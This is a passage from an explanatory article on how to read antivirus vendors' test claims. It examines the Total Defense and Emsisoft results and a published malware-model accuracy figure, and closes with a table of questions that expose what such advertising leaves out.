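The company also describes the test as focused on how accurately products detect malware in scans. That was the purpose of AV-Comparatives' older file test, but the current award also reflects what products stop at runtime, so the description makes Total Defense's result sound narrower than it was. Its scans detected 97.2% of the samples and missed 280. Roughly 270 of those must still have failed to infect the machine, most likely because behavioural detection stopped them.

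### Emsisoft's 100%

Emsisoft advertised that its Enterprise Security + EDR product blocked all 421 samples in AVLab's March 2026 test, which matches AVLab's result. Emsisoft also describes its settings and where it stopped the attacks, which is more than many vendors do. But the company doesn't mention that 13 of the other 16 products also blocked every sample.

Emsisoft stopped 338 samples (80.29%) at what it calls the web layer and 83 (19.71%) at runtime. AVLab's category for early blocks also includes files that a product detects after the browser has saved them to disk, so the first figure isn't purely a result for the web filter. The second figure is good evidence about runtime protection, but it comes from a much smaller test than the full set of 421 samples. Stopping all 83 is compatible with missing up to 3.5% of similar samples, compared with 0.7% for stopping all 421.

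Emsisoft also advertises an average "remediation time" of 4.67 seconds, which it describes as the time taken to remove a threat completely and reverse its changes. AVLab, which starts the clock when the browser downloads the malware, says more cautiously that the product has "at least partially stopped" the threat by the end of that time. The average also includes samples that never ran, so in most cases there was nothing to reverse. The figure therefore doesn't measure how long Emsisoft takes to repair an infected computer.

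### Accuracy claims about a single model

A claim about a model can leave out even more. In 2025, Bragança and colleagues reported 98.5% accuracy on data where 8.9% of the Android apps were labelled malware. That figure doesn't show which mistakes their model made. If every error was a missed malicious app, the model detected only about 83% of the malware. If every error was a false alarm, it detected all the malware but flagged about 1.6% of the harmless apps.

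A reader who knows only that the accuracy was 98.5% can't tell whether the test apps were newer than the training apps, how the researchers decided which apps were malicious, or how well the model would detect an app altered to evade it.

### Questions to ask about a claim

Companies that advertise test results have to obey ordinary advertising law. AMTSO reminds them that claims must be truthful, fair and supported by evidence, and refers to the US Federal Trade Commission's guides on endorsements. Complying with AMTSO's standard does not guarantee that an advertisement is legal. In the Qihoo and Tencent cases, the laboratories themselves penalized the companies by withdrawing certifications and rankings.

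The headlines from Total Defense and Emsisoft are both accurate, so a buyer has to check what they leave out. The table applies seven questions to Emsisoft's claim.

| Question | Answer for Emsisoft's 100% |
|---|---|
| Which product and settings? | Enterprise Security + EDR with default settings, plus EDR, rollback, browser protection and automatic repair of unwanted programs switched on |
| Which samples, and how old? | Windows malware from public feeds and AVLab's own traps for attackers; each link had to be working, but the age of the malware isn't given |
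| How many? | 421, so the true miss rate could be as high as 0.7% if the samples were independent |
| What false-alarm rate? | Not given, and AVLab's test plan doesn't describe a false-alarm test |
| Who chose to take part? | AVLab selects products and vendors can ask to join; they can also opt out after giving feedback |
| Who paid? | Emsisoft doesn't say whether it paid; AVLab charges for continuous participation and the use of its certificates |
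| Could an attacker adapt? | No, AVLab gave every product the same samples and didn't revise them |

The missing false-alarm rate is the easiest gap to overlook. A product that blocked every download would have received the same EXCELLENT certificate. Emsisoft's product presumably lets customers download ordinary software, but a buyer who wants to know how often it wrongly blocks such software will need a different test.
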